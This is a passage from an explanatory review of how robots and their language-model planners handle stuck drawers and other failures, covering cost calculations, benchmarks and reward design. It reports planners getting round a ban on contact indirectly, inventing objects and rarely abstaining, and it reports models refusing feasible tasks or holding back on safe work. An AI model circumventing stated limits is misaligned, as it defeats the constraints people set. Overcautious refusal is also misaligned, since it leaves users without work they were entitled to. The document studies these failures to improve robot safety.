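Like KnowNo's guarantee, the calculation is least trustworthy in unfamiliar situations, which is when the robot most needs it. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter. The researchers gave models from 2025 very hard exam questions, with one point for a right answer, none for declining and a penalty for a wrong one. The models kept answering almost everything, even when the penalty was 100 points. Applying the expected-cost rule to each model's stated confidence improved every model's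 score. But because the models were overconfident, every score was still below zero, which is what a model would have earned by declining every question.

In the drawer example, the decision to pull assumes that the camera misses one leaning person in 20. If it missed one in five, which is plausible for a small child behind a counter, asking would be better. Pathak and Krishna recommend measuring a robot's accuracy on staged failures before deploying it, instead of relying on its confidence. That is good advice for failures that engineers can foresee, such as latches and swollen wood.

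People will also disagree about how bad each outcome is. A landlord and a tenant may put different prices on a split drawer front, and few parents would agree to any price for a child's crushed fingers. Sometimes the disagreement doesn't affect the choice. Before the robot looks, asking is better than pulling harder even if the penalty for hurting a person is zero, because the risk of breaking a latch is enough to rule out pulling. After it looks, pulling harder is better unless that penalty is raised from 200 to somewhat over 700, and reasonable people could disagree about whether it should be that high.

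Designers can avoid part of the argument by setting a limit on the probability of severe harm that no benefit can override. When Derner added such a limit to CATWAY, the average cost rose by at most 0.004 per instruction. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) also varies the cost of a question, setting it high just after the robot has asked one and lowering it over time to discourage repeated interruptions.

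Delay also adds to the loss. Suppose a pan is on fire, the fire blanket is in the drawer and each second of delay adds 5 units of loss. A five-second look would then bring the total to 29, more than the 26.6 for pulling harder, provided the pull opened the drawer at once. Turning off the hob and calling someone would probably be better than either. When there is no time to calculate, the robot has to rely on a rule its designers worked out beforehand.

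### Reversibility and caution

A robot can reduce all three problems by starting with responses it can undo. If it eases off the handle and looks around, it loses a few seconds and keeps every other option. A wrong probability estimate then does little damage, and nobody has to agree on how bad an injury would be if the response cannot cause one. The robot also gains time to think, unless the delay is dangerous.

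Reversible actions can also provide information. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) points out that when a user can correct an agent afterwards, acting can be informative in the same way as asking. If a robot opens the wrong drawer, somebody will tell it which one they meant, but if it splits the drawer front, the damage is harder to correct.

Some failures are easier to reverse than others. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) sorts robot failures into four levels by what the robot must do to recover. At the first level, it only has to repeat the action, and at the second it has to change its grip or path. At the third it must first restore an object, such as a cup it has knocked over, and at the fourth it must clear or repair the surroundings. A robot could use such levels as rough severity ratings without estimating what anything is worth. It would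 need a further level for harm that it can't undo, such as an injury.

The robot can also default to caution by choosing the response with the least bad worst case when the expected costs are close or none of the listed causes explains the evidence well. In the drawer example, it would ask, because asking has a cost of at most 5, while pulling harder could have a cost of 200. As earlier cases showed, stopping can be dangerous and helpers can be overloaded, so stopping or asking is not always the cautious response.

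Caution also has drawbacks when nothing is wrong. After the look, asking then leads to a loss about 2.6 higher than pulling. That extra loss is worth accepting if the true chance that a person is there is 5%, but not if it is 0.5%. On the household tasks, CATWAY carried out 72% of the clear instructions, compared with 92% for the same models deciding directly. In Cui and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5.5 held back in 42.1% of the unfolding tasks where it could safely have carried on, and handed 22.2% of the failures it could have fixed to a person. GPT-6 Astra held back in only 26.3% of the safe tasks, but it carried on in 7.0% of the cases that needed an intervention, about twice Claude's rate.

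The robot can relax the default as it gathers evidence about a particular drawer. Once it has freed the same sticky drawer 20 times with a slightly firmer pull, it can replace its guesses about friction and latches with measurements, and it can usually pull without asking. It should still check for people every time, because the earlier pulls can't tell it whether someone is leaning on the drawer now.

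## What habits does training give an agent?

A robot that doesn't calculate the expected consequences of its options will respond to a stuck drawer in whatever way its training has made most likely. Engineers may train it to imitate recorded demonstrations, reward it for success as it learns by trial and error, or give it a planner built on a language model trained to be helpful. Any of these methods could make a robot keep trying when it should stop. Researchers have observed some of the resulting habits, while others are predictions based on how the training works.

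### Learning only from successes

In imitation learning, people demonstrate a task many times, for example by guiding the robot's arm, and training adjusts the policy to reproduce their movements. In simplified form, it minimises the average of

‖π(s, ℓ) − a‖²

over all the demonstrations, where s is what the robot senses, ℓ is the instruction, a is the demonstrated movement and π(s, ℓ) is the movement the policy would make. If the demonstrations are all successes, they include no moment at which the robot has pulled for two seconds and the drawer is still shut. The policy will output some movement if this happens in a kitchen, but its training never corrected that movement. Peng and colleagues suggested a similar explanation for policies that missed an object and then carried the empty gripper to the destination.

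In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested what such policies do when familiar tasks change. They modified LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks for testing VLAs, in which the test scenes are almost identical to the training scenes. They changed the colour or size of the objects, moved the objects, reworded the instruction, asked for a different task or altered the background. Three VLAs that succeeded more than 90% of the time on the original tasks succeeded far less often on some of the changed ones, in some cases 0% of the time. When the objects were moved in one group of tasks, π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time, but π0 and an older model, OpenVLA, never did.

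Individual runs revealed more than the scores. In one task, the robot had to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers removed the bottle, the arm reached for its usual place and grasped at empty air. When they replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. Replacing the instruction with random letters hardly changed the movement. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the models had memorised sequences of actions and the layout of the scenes, and did not understand the task or check what was in front of them.

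### What the policies had memorised

*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found that part of this evidence was unsound. When LIBERO-PRO changed an instruction, its released code still gave the policy the original one. If the task had changed too, the code scored the policy on the new task, so a policy that perfectly followed the instruction it received would have failed. Success on reworded instructions was not evidence of robustness either, because the policy never received the new wording. If the test with random letters used the same code, it has the same flaw. The bug did not affect the tests that moved or removed objects, since those did not change the instruction.

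Chen and colleagues fixed the bug and tested π0.5 and another VLA, GR00T-N1.7. These are their success rates, averaged over four groups of ten tasks:

| Change | Does the familiar movement still work? | π0.5 | GR00T-N1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 96% | 93% |
| Reworded instruction | Yes | 96% | 92% |
| Different-looking objects | Usually | 87% | 77% |
| Objects in swapped positions | No | 27% | 1% |
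| Different task | No | 26% | 20% |

So the collapse was real, but it came mainly when the robot had to do something different from what it had practised.

The researchers classified 381 runs in which they had changed the instruction or the scene, to find out what π0.5 did when it failed. It carried out the original task in 52% of them and some other task from its training in 15%. It did what the change required, or came close, in 27%, and only 4% had no coherent movement. Excluding runs where the change was mild enough that the familiar behaviour could still be correct, π0.5 fell back on familiar behaviour 87% of the time.

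In nine of the runs, the researchers kept the original instruction but put the wrong object where the right one usually stood, then shifted it by 10 cm. The arm reached for the wrong object every time, but it reached to the object's new position. A policy replaying a fixed movement would have closed its gripper 10 cm from the object.

Instructions influenced which task π0.5 chose, but often led it to the wrong one. When the researchers changed several parts of an instruction at once, the policy switched in 21 of 30 runs to another task it had practised. If the wording had no effect, it would have continued with the original task.

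To test whether the model's internal state was responsible for that choice, Chen and colleagues replaced the activations that guide π0.5's movements with activations from a different task. The arm then ended up nearer to the other task's object in 109 of 200 runs, compared with none of 200 without the replacement. It never completed the other task, so the replacement redirected the arm without transferring the whole skill.

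These results partly correct the memorisation account, because the policies had memorised which tasks to carry out but still used the camera to adjust their movements. The salad dressing test is consistent with this, since an arm with no bottle to follow might well go to the bottle's usual place.

The training objective helps explain the habit. If every demonstration of an instruction uses roughly the same movement, a policy can imitate them all by using the instruction to choose the movement and the camera images to guide it. Checking that the object is the right one would not reduce the imitation error, so training does not encourage it. More demonstrations of the same kind don't help much. When Chen and colleagues quadrupled the number of demonstrations, success with swapped objects or different tasks stayed at least 34 percentage points below success on the original tasks.

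Told to "open the drawer under the sink", a robot with this habit might choose its usual pull and guide its gripper accurately to the handle of a dummy panel. An observer could easily mistake that accuracy for understanding. Chen and colleagues did not measure how hard their robots pulled or how long they kept trying, so their study does not show what the robot would do once the panel failed to move.

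### Rewards for success alone

In reinforcement learning, unlike imitation, the robot encounters failures during training and can discover ways to recover from them. What it learns depends on the reward. Liao and colleagues' simulated arm, for example, received a reward for operating a widget and almost no penalty for straining against a stuck one.

Suppose a robot earns 1 point if the drawer opens and nothing if it doesn't. If the next pull has a probability p of working, pulling earns p points on average and stopping earns nothing, so the robot should pull again however small p is. In the earlier latch example, the chance of success was only 6% after four failed pulls, but under this reward a fifth pull would still be better than stopping.

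A penalty for damage changes the answer. If each pull has a probability d of breaking something, and the penalty for that is D, the robot should stop once

p < d × D

With a 1% chance of damage and a penalty of 20 points, the right-hand side is 0.2, so the robot should stop well before the fifth pull. Engineers would also need to reward the robot for asking a person, or at least for stopping safely, if they want it to do either rather than wander around the kitchen until time runs out.

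Discounting later rewards can also encourage force. Liao and colleagues used a discount of 0.99 per time step, which makes a reward of 1 worth 0.37 if it is 100 steps away and 0.82 if it is 20 steps away. If a gentle pull always opened the drawer after 100 steps, while a hard pull opened it after 20 steps half the time and otherwise tore off the handle, the gentle pull would be worth 0.37 and the hard pull 0.41 on average. Without a penalty for damage, training would therefore favor the hard pull.

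These conclusions are deduced from the reward, and a real policy may not find the best strategy. Chen and colleagues tested more directly whether rewarding success removes habits learned by imitation. They took a version of π0.5 that had been trained by imitation and trained it further on the familiar tasks, with a reward for success. Its success rate during this training rose from about 80% to 88%, but its success rate with swapped objects or different tasks stayed within 4 points of where it had started. They ran this training only once and fairly briefly, but the result makes sense because the familiar scenes never required the robot to choose differently. Similarly, a robot that trains only on drawers that open has no chance to learn when to give up.

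### When people and animals stop getting a reward

Psychologists study a similar situation, which they call extinction, by training a person or animal to do something for a reward and then withholding the reward. Some have reported an extinction burst, in which the behaviour temporarily becomes more frequent or forceful before it fades. Everyday examples would be shouting at someone who doesn't understand your language, or jabbing at a lift button that doesn't light up.

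Bursts are less dependable than these examples suggest. In one early experiment, children aged three to eight pushed a lever harder in the first four trials without a reward than in the last four with one. Another experiment found a similar increase in rats. But *Response-force changes early in extinction with and without a changing force criterion* (Alessandri and Lattal, 2025) points out that, while rewards were available, both experiments recorded force only up to the level that earned a reward. They removed this limit when the rewards stopped, so the increases may have come from the recording method.

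Alessandri and Lattal asked 15 students to press a sensor with their left thumb. A student earned a point, worth one euro cent, for each second in which the force came within a set range. For some students the range stayed the same, and for others it moved down in steps. After 12 to 20 minutes of practice and a short break, the points stopped for five minutes.

Alessandri and Lattal found no systematic evidence of a burst of force when the points stopped. On average, the students pressed harder in the first minute without points than in the last minute with them, but some pressed no harder or even more gently. Whether there was a burst also depended on the definition. All the students had higher peaks in the first unrewarded minute than in the last rewarded one, but only five of the 15 ever exceeded their strongest press from the practice sessions (leaving out the first two minutes), and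 one of those did so near the end of the unrewarded period. The force also became more variable, so some of the peaks may have been part of that variation. Three of the ten students with a fixed range had also pressed hard at the start of practice sessions, when points were still available.

In 1995, Lerman and Iwata reviewed treatments in which therapists stopped rewarding harmful behaviour, such as self-injury. They found bursts more likely when this was the only treatment than when therapists combined it with another, such as rewarding a different behaviour. *Prevalence of resurgence of destructive behavior when thinning reinforcement schedules* notes that bursts may seem relatively uncommon partly because Lerman and Iwata counted one only if the behaviour exceeded its highest level before treatment.

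People and animals tend to keep trying for longer after rewards stop if they were previously rewarded only some of the time. One explanation is that they take longer to notice the change. If an action has worked 90% of the time, two failures in a row have a 1% chance of happening by luck, but if it has worked 10% of the time, it takes 44 failures in a row to be that unlikely. Another explanation is that they have often received a reward just after a run of failures, so failing becomes a cue to continue.

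Both explanations could apply to a robot. In the earlier example, a drawer has a 30% chance of being latched. If each pull on an unlatched drawer works half the time, then after ten failures the next pull has about a 0.1% chance of success. If each pull works only 10% of the time, that chance is still 4.5%. A robot that has learned from sticky drawers therefore has a better reason to keep pulling. If reinforcement learning often rewards the third or fourth pull, it may teach the robot to treat a failed pull as a reason to pull again, even on a drawer that isn't sticky.

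The analogy no longer holds once training ends. In people and animals, extinction is a kind of learning, and the behaviour usually fades. A robot with fixed weights doesn't learn from the missing reward, so it may keep trying indefinitely unless it has a memory of its failures or a limit on attempts. The virtual spring in the arm's controller can also make a robot pull harder after a failure without any learning, so engineers who see the force rise should check the controller before they look for a burst like those in the psychology experiments.

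### Language models that say yes

Developers usually train a language model to give answers that people rate as helpful. This could make it a poor judge of when not to act. A rater may prefer a plan for opening a drawer to a question about whether the drawer is locked, especially if the rater can't see the drawer. The model could then learn to favour complete plans even when it lacks the information to make them. This is plausible, but testing it would require comparing the same model before and after this training.

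Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, measured how often planners attempt instructions they should question. Their benchmark, RoboAbstention, tests abstention, which means holding back from an instruction that is unclear, impossible or based on a false assumption, and saying so. The researchers took 250 images from each of five robotics datasets, making 1,250 in all. A language model listed the objects in each image, and fixed rules and templates turned the lists into 6,069 instructions that a robot should not simply carry out. This table gives the eight categories and how often two of the models abstained:

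| Problem | Example | Instructions | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing object | Fetch a rubber duck that isn't there | 1,250 | 75.2% | 31.7% |
| Ambiguous object | Move "the wooden block" when there are several | 420 | 6.0% | 1.9% |
| Personal preference | Hand over "my favorite drink" | 242 | 31.8% | 60.3% |
| Too little detail | "Move that over there" | 1,246 | 20.5% | 2.6% |
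| Physically impossible | Put a keyboard inside a cup | 50 | 26.0% | 6.0% |
| Missing ability | Check whether an orange smells bad | 1,067 | 44.8% | 19.6% |
| Contradiction | Hand over a block without touching it | 837 | 36.3% | 16.6% |
| False assumption | Turn off a monitor that is already off | 957 | 28.5% | 7.0% |
| All | | 6,069 | 39.0% | 16.5% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest overall abstention rate of the six main models. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google designed for robots, did worse than Flash in every category except personal preferences. Within the GPT-5.4 family, larger models abstained about as often as smaller ones. More reasoning did not help either, as GPT-5.4 Mini abstained on 14.2% of instructions without reasoning and 9.8% at the highest reasoning level. Yeke and colleagues suggest that the extra reasoning may help a model find workarounds instead of recognising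 that it should not act.

The researchers used a language model to sort GPT-5.4's mistakes by type. In 964 cases, the largest group, GPT-5.4 picked one of several possible objects without asking which the user meant. In 430 cases, it invented an object, such as a red card beside a box. In 134, it assumed something about the scene that the image did not support, for example that a door was already open. In 137, it got around a ban on contact indirectly, such as by using a cloth to push a cup it had been told not to touch. A planner with this habit might respond to "don't force the drawer" by levering it open with a spoon.

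Some responses counted as mistakes would be sensible in a real kitchen. In 90 cases, GPT-5.4 planned a small test and would continue only if it went well, such as nudging a lid to see whether it moved smoothly before opening the box. A robot should test a stuck drawer with a gentle pull in much the same way. Turning off a monitor that is already off is also unlikely to do harm, provided the button doesn't turn it back on. The low scores therefore overstate how often the models would cause trouble. The labels also depend on each image's object list, so a missing object could make a reasonable instruction look impossible.

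The instructions to the planner probably contributed to the low scores too. The default prompt told the model to be "action-oriented" and describe what it would do to complete the task, but did not mention that it could decline. On a sample of 1,000 instructions, Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 abstained 18.2% of the time with this prompt. Adding a policy that explained when to abstain raised the rate to 90.8%, and adding examples as well raised it to 93.6%. GPT-5.4 Mini's rate rose from 15.4% to 88.6%. The models could evidently recognise most of the problems, but did not treat them as reasons to abstain until the prompt told them to. However, the policy had the advantage of describing the same eight kinds of problem that the benchmark tests.

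Every instruction in RoboAbstention calls for abstention, so the planner's score of 93.6% shows only how often it abstained when it should have. A robot that refused everything would score 100%. Yeke and colleagues did not measure how often the new prompts made the models refuse valid instructions, though the tests of CATWAY and Claude Opus 5.5 showed that caution can make a system hold back when it could safely act.

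### Too many questions and too many attempts

Language models can also hold back when they shouldn't. In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) had six models control a small wheeled robot with a camera and a tray but no arms. The models' tasks included finding a package of butter, delivering it and returning to the charging dock. The best model completed 40% of its trials, while people steering the same robot completed 95%.

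Llama 4 Maverick refused to fetch the butter because the robot had no arms, even though its prompt explained that people could put things on the tray. Gemini Robotics ER 1.5, the predecessor of the model that abstained so rarely in RoboAbstention, asked so many questions that it failed three runs of the full delivery task, although it had been told to ask only when necessary. Training a model for robotics therefore doesn't always make it too willing to act, but the two tests are too different to show what changed between the versions.

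A model that asks many questions may still fail to ask the important one. In one task, the user had moved away from the desk marked on the robot's map, and the robot had to notice and either ask where the user was or keep looking. All six models failed all five of their attempts. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

While developing Butter-Bench, Sharrock and colleagues also saw a robot repeatedly fail at the same action. Its battery was running low and its charging dock had malfunctioned. Claude Sonnet 3.5, which was controlling the robot, tried to dock and received a timeout error. It reported the battery level, suggested checking that the dock was visible, said that someone might need to move the robot, and asked whether to try again. This was a good response to a failure it couldn't fix. But the system replied with the same instruction to dock, and repeated it after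 each further failure.

After more than 20 rounds, the model was writing mock error messages, notes from a therapy session for the robot and lyrics for a musical about docking. Sharrock and colleagues could not reproduce this with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 used more capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt, but did nothing as dramatic.

The repeated attempts are more relevant to a stuck drawer than the strange text that attracted attention. The model recommended human help after its first failure, but the surrounding software had no way to act on that request and kept restarting the task. A tendency in the model to keep trying therefore does not explain why the robot continued. A household robot could keep pulling on a stuck drawer for the same reason, even if its planner had correctly asked for help after the first pull.

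## Can training and instructions produce better responses?

Engineers can try to change these habits by adding failures to a robot's training, having people correct it, varying its practice, changing its rewards or giving it written rules. Several of these methods have made robots better at finishing tasks, but there is much less evidence that they teach a robot when to give up or ask.

### Training on failures

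*FailSafe* (Lin, Duan and colleagues, 2025) automatically generates failures and matching corrections in simulation, to supply the examples of recovery that successful demonstrations lack. Normally, a motion planner computes a path that takes the arm through a series of poses. FailSafe shifts or rotates one of these poses, or freezes the arm for a while, and keeps the run if the task then fails. To find a correction, it calculates the movement from a pose in the failed run to a pose in the successful one. It then replays the task with that movement included and saves the example only if the robot succeeds.

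The researchers used three tasks (picking up, pushing and stacking cubes) to produce about 131,000 pairs of failures and corrections, and trained a vision-language model on them. This model checks on a vision-language-action model (VLA) every ten steps. If it detects a failure, it moves the arm itself and then returns control to the VLA. Over 75 runs with each VLA, it raised the success rate of OpenVLA from 14.7% to 37.3%, of OpenVLA-OFT from 90.7% to 98.7%, and of π0-FAST from 78.7% to 82.7%, which is only three more successes.

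FailSafe also helped with a different robot arm and with objects that were not in its training data, where OpenVLA-OFT improved from 53.3% to 70.7%. But Lin and colleagues did not test FailSafe on kinds of failure left out of its training, and they note that it can't yet correct errors that concern the object instead of the arm's motion.

FailSafe's recovery data could teach a robot to pull harder on a stuck drawer. FailSafe corrects a frozen arm by moving it to a pose 3 to 10 steps further along the path, which makes sense if the policy has stalled. But an arm held still by a drawer could look much the same to a camera. The correction would then move the arm's target further from its hand, and with a stiffness of 500 N/m, every extra 5 cm would add 25 N to the pull.

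Designers who choose the failures in advance will also miss some that robots make. In *Failing Forward*, Zheng, Marri and colleagues (2026) therefore ran a trained VLA and collected its failed attempts. They used a motion planner to correct some of them and added the corrected runs to the successful ones as examples to imitate. They used the uncorrected failures to train a second action generator to produce the kinds of movement that lead to failure.

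The robot uses both generators when it acts. A VLA of this type starts with random numbers and refines them into a movement over several steps. In simplified form, each refinement follows

v = v_success − λ × v_failure, with λ = α × (1 − cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the two generators' suggestions and α sets the strength of the effect. When an arm starts reaching for an object, successful and failed attempts look alike, so θ is small and the failure generator has little influence. If the suggestions diverge later, the robot steers away from the failed movement more strongly.

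These are the average success rates in simulation:

| Training | Five familiar tasks | Three tasks with new objects or clutter |
|---|---|---|
| Successes only | 56.0% | 13.8% |
| Successes and corrected failures | 70.0% | 49.8% |
| The same, plus steering away from failures | 80.3% | 58.2% |

Most of the gain in the unfamiliar scenes came from the corrected runs. Some of it may be due to the extra data, but corrected runs also helped when the total stayed the same. When Zheng and colleagues replaced half of 1,500 successful runs with corrected ones, success rose on all three tasks, from 39.3% to 46.0% on the hardest. On a real arm picking up a yellow cube, steering away from failures raised successes from 25 to 46 out of 50. Two of the five starting positions accounted for 16 of the 21 extra successes.

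The method did not stop the robot from repeating familiar movements. On LIBERO-PRO's long tasks with moved objects, it succeeded only 8.2% of the time. When the researchers sorted 424 failed attempts from one task, 63% were failed grasps and 23% involved no attempt at the action. None of their categories covered an object that would not move. Like FailSafe, the study did not test kinds of failure that were missing from training, so we can't infer that a robot that has learned from bad grasps would handle a latch any better. The robot also could not learn to ask for help, because both generators produce only movements.

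### Learning from people who take over

A person can show a robot how to recover from the mistakes it actually makes by taking control when it errs. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the company Physical Intelligence used such corrections in *π*0.6* to train a VLA to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso.

The robot attempts a task many times, and people mark each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an expert takes over by remote control to correct it. The reward at each step is

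- 0 if the attempt ends there in success
- −C_fail, a large penalty, if it ends there in failure
- −1 otherwise.

A separate network learns to predict the total reward from each moment to the end of the attempt. Actions that turn out sufficiently better than predicted get the label "Advantage: positive", and the rest get "Advantage: negative". The policy trains on both kinds of action with the label as part of its input, and after training it always receives the positive label. The researchers gave every human correction the positive label because they assumed that experts make good corrections.

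The full method more than doubled the number of successful attempts per hour at espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made espresso for 13 hours without a break. But the robot also improved without corrections. Its success rate at folding T-shirts and shorts rose above 90% when it trained only on its own attempts, and it learned to fold a shirt with the collar facing up 97% of the time. Amin and colleagues think corrections mainly help with large mistakes and can't reliably improve subtler qualities such as speed.

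This training teaches a robot to recover, but not to ask. The expert decides when to step in, and the robot has no action for requesting help. If the people marking the attempts count a safe stop as a failure, the reward also encourages persistence. Suppose that another try takes n steps and works with probability p. Trying again then pays whenever

p × C_fail > n

If failure carries a penalty of 1,000 points and another try takes 50 steps at one point each, the robot should try again whenever its chance of success is above 5%. Tearing off the handle is penalized no more than stopping safely, since both count as failures. The simplest remedy is for people to mark a justified stop as a success.

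Engineers also need to consider what the experts demonstrate. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts the method to a humanoid for shops and likewise treats every human correction as good behaviour, regardless of the network's estimate. If an operator yanks a stuck drawer open, the robot will learn to do the same. Operators could instead demonstrate letting go and asking. Engineers could also use the moments when operators took over as examples of when the robot should have asked.

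### Practice with varied objects

Engineers often vary a simulation so that a policy can't rely on one set of physical properties. This is called domain randomisation. Before each attempt, the simulator draws new values for friction, mass and other properties, and training maximises the average reward over all of them:

average over θ of R(π, θ)

Here θ is one set of drawer properties, π is the policy, and R is the reward the policy earns on a drawer with those properties. The robot doesn't know θ, so it has to infer it from how the drawer responds. To do this, the policy needs a memory of the robot's recent movements and the forces it felt.

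The choice of simulated drawers matters as much as how much they vary. If every drawer opens at somewhere between 5 and 40 N, the best policy is to pull harder, up to 40 N, until it opens. The simulator should therefore also include latched drawers, dummy panels and drawers with a person leaning on them.

Pathak and Krishna trained a classifier to identify weak grip, heavy objects and slippery surfaces from force data. When it was trained on mild cases and tested on severe ones, or the reverse, it still identified at least 95% of the causes. The force patterns therefore carried over to new severities, but the causes were the same, and the test measured diagnosis rather than a robot's response. Training on varied data is not enough if the wrong properties vary. Another of their classifiers diagnosed 99.8% of failed placements from camera images, but only 60.5% from new camera angles, because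 one of the causes moved the container and the classifier had learned where the container appeared in the image.

Pilots offer a useful comparison. Some of the researchers who had surprised pilots with a simulated stall later tested whether unpredictable practice prepares people better. Twenty airline pilots practised handling engine and rudder failures in a simulated light aircraft. Half knew which failure was coming and often repeated the same run. The other half faced the failures in mixed order, with varying timing and wind, and learned what had gone wrong only after their first attempt at each. Both groups practised for about 30 minutes.

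In the main test, one engine gradually lost power and the rudder later lost most of its effect. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Three pilots in the predictable group added power when they lost roll control, which made the problem worse. During practice, however, the varied group had taken longer to identify some of the failures. A robot may likewise score lower during varied training even as it becomes better prepared.

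The pilots also faced a false airspeed reading, which was unrelated to what they had practised. The two groups did not differ significantly on this test. Varied practice helped pilots apply a principle they had learned to a new situation, but did not make them noticeably better at handling surprises in general. The groups were small. The tests also came straight after practice, so the benefit may not last. The result is a reason to include every important kind of obstacle in a robot's training, since practice with stiff drawers may not help much with locked ones.

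### Making restraint pay

To correct a reward that counts only opened drawers, engineers can add terms for force, questions and stopping:

R = 10 × O + J × S − w × E − c × Q

O is 1 if the drawer opens and 0 if not. S is 1 if the robot leaves a drawer shut when it should stay shut. E is how far the peak pull exceeds the force cap, in newtons, and Q is the number of questions. The weights J, w and c determine how much each term counts.

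Suppose that 30% of stuck drawers have a child lock and the rest are merely stiff. A stiff drawer opens at the cap of 20 N, and a lock breaks at 100 N. If the robot asks, the person always answers correctly, and the robot opens a stiff drawer or leaves a locked one shut. With invented weights of w = 0.25, c = 1 and J = 5, the average rewards change as follows when engineers add one term at a time:

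| Reward | Pull harder | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening only | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| With the force penalty | 4 | 7 | 0 |
| With the cost of asking as well | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| With credit for a justified stop as well | 4 | 7.5 | 1.5 |

Under the initial scoring, pulling harder earns full marks because breaking the lock counts as opening the drawer. The force penalty is enough to make asking score higher. Credit for a justified stop increases asking's advantage and also rewards stopping when nobody is available to ask.

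The best response also depends on how likely the robot thinks a lock is. If that probability is q, asking beats pulling when q > c/15, and it beats stopping when q < 1 − c/10. The cost of a question therefore controls how wide a range of drawers the robot asks about:

| Cost of a question | Pull harder if a lock is | Ask if a lock is | Stop if a lock is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | under 0.07% likely | 0.07% to 99.9% likely | over 99.9% likely |
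| 1 | under 6.7% likely | 6.7% to 90% likely | over 90% likely |
| 3 | under 20% likely | 20% to 70% likely | over 70% likely |
| 6 or more | under 40% likely | Never | over 40% likely |

If the penalty for asking a question is 0.01, the robot will ask about almost every drawer. Raising the penalty to 6 means it will never ask, and will pull hard on drawers that have up to a 40% chance of being locked.

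Credit for stopping also has to depend on whether the robot was right to stop. If engineers gave 5 points for every stop, stopping would earn more than pulling in this example, and a robot with nobody to ask would learn to leave stiff drawers shut. A simulator can check whether a stop was right because it has a record of which drawers are locked, but in a real home somebody would have to check the drawer.

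### Robots trained to ask or give up

Experiments with rewards for asking have so far mostly involved finding and fetching objects, without difficult physical contact. In *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated household robot to fetch objects from vague instructions, such as "bring the cup" in a home with several cups. They used a language model with access to the simulator's data to determine in advance which questions would identify the right object, and rewarded the robot for asking them. The robot outperformed the other methods tested, including GPT-4o, in new homes and on tasks that needed more questions than those in training. When the researchers rewarded only task progress, not good questions, it did little better than chance.

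*PACT* (2026) describes a reward for a household assistant that has to decide whether to ask what a person wants. The assistant earns 1 for correctly going ahead without a question and 1 − c for asking a necessary one. It earns −c for an unnecessary question and −1 for failing to ask when it needed to. If p is the probability that a question is needed, asking earns p − c on average and not asking earns 1 − 2p, so the assistant should ask when

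p > (1 + c) / 3

Even if questions carry no penalty, the assistant should not ask until p exceeds one third, because it earns a point for correctly staying silent. This threshold prevents the constant asking in the drawer example, but if c reaches 2, the assistant will never ask. PACT also limits the number of questions per day.

A robot can learn from how much people's help has achieved in the past, too. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, a robot exploring an area earned 1 point for each step that revealed new ground and lost 1 for each step that didn't. If it asked for help and the person's directions led to progress, it earned

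1 + 10 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

where Δ is the extra area explored. This is more than 6 points for any progress at all, so one might expect the robot to ask constantly. It didn't, perhaps because it trained on recorded missions, with a method that discourages choices that are rare in the recordings.

Twenty people, most of them novices, then supervised a real four-legged robot while checking the objects it had detected. In ten minutes, the trained robot asked for help 10.7 times on average, compared with 17.0 for one that followed fixed rules about being stuck or slow. The trained robot also explored more ground (678 square metres against 596), and people reported a lower workload with it, but they did not trust it more.

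Training can teach a robot to give up too soon. In *VLN-NF*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent simulated robots to look for objects, half of which were not in the room named in the instruction. When they added a "not found" option and trained a robot to imitate good searches, it tended to choose that option before searching properly. They suggest that this happens because many different searches are reasonable and the examples don't show when a search is complete.

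They designed a score that discourages this. If the robot reaches the right room and gives the right answer, it scores

C × (shorter search length / longer search length)

where C is the share of the room's objects it has seen, and the two lengths are those of its own search and a reference search. A robot that correctly reports a missing object after seeing 40% of the room on a search half as long as the reference scores only 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Credit for stopping at a drawer could work in a similar way, with full marks only if the robot had first made a gentle test pull and looked for a catch.

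A model can also learn to decline in only some of the cases where it should. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports on a model trained on 12,000 examples, half of which taught it to reject false statements about valid images. After this training, its rate of unsupported answers to reasonable questions about invalid images rose from 0.447 to 0.739. Training aimed at this problem lowered the rate to 0.061. The comparison used a single training run, but it suggests that a robot trained to report a missing mug may still fail to report that it can't tell why a drawer is stuck.

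Asking also helps only if the robot understands the answer. In Pathak and Krishna's simulations, people's replies at first used the same words as the robot's list of causes. When the replies described the problem as a person might ("it kept sliding right out of the fingers"), one model's success rate after asking fell from 79% to 54% and another's from 77% to 48%. Two other models' rates hardly changed. Training should therefore include the vague and roundabout answers that people give.

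### Written rules

Developers can also tell a model how to behave. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to take special care before destructive actions, because pausing for human confirmation is usually most worth the delay at that point. On long tasks, Anthropic encourages Claude to find ways to ask questions or keep its choices reversible while continuing other work. This guidance is sensible for a robot facing a stuck drawer, although Anthropic wrote it for a general-purpose model, not specifically for robots.

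Google DeepMind wrote a "Robot Constitution" for AutoRT, a 2024 system in which language models proposed tasks for a fleet of robots. Under its rules, the models were to avoid tasks that involved people, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances. The rules mostly concern which tasks a robot may start, and offer little help when a permitted task goes wrong. The robots also stopped automatically if the force on their joints passed a threshold, and a person with an off switch kept them in sight.

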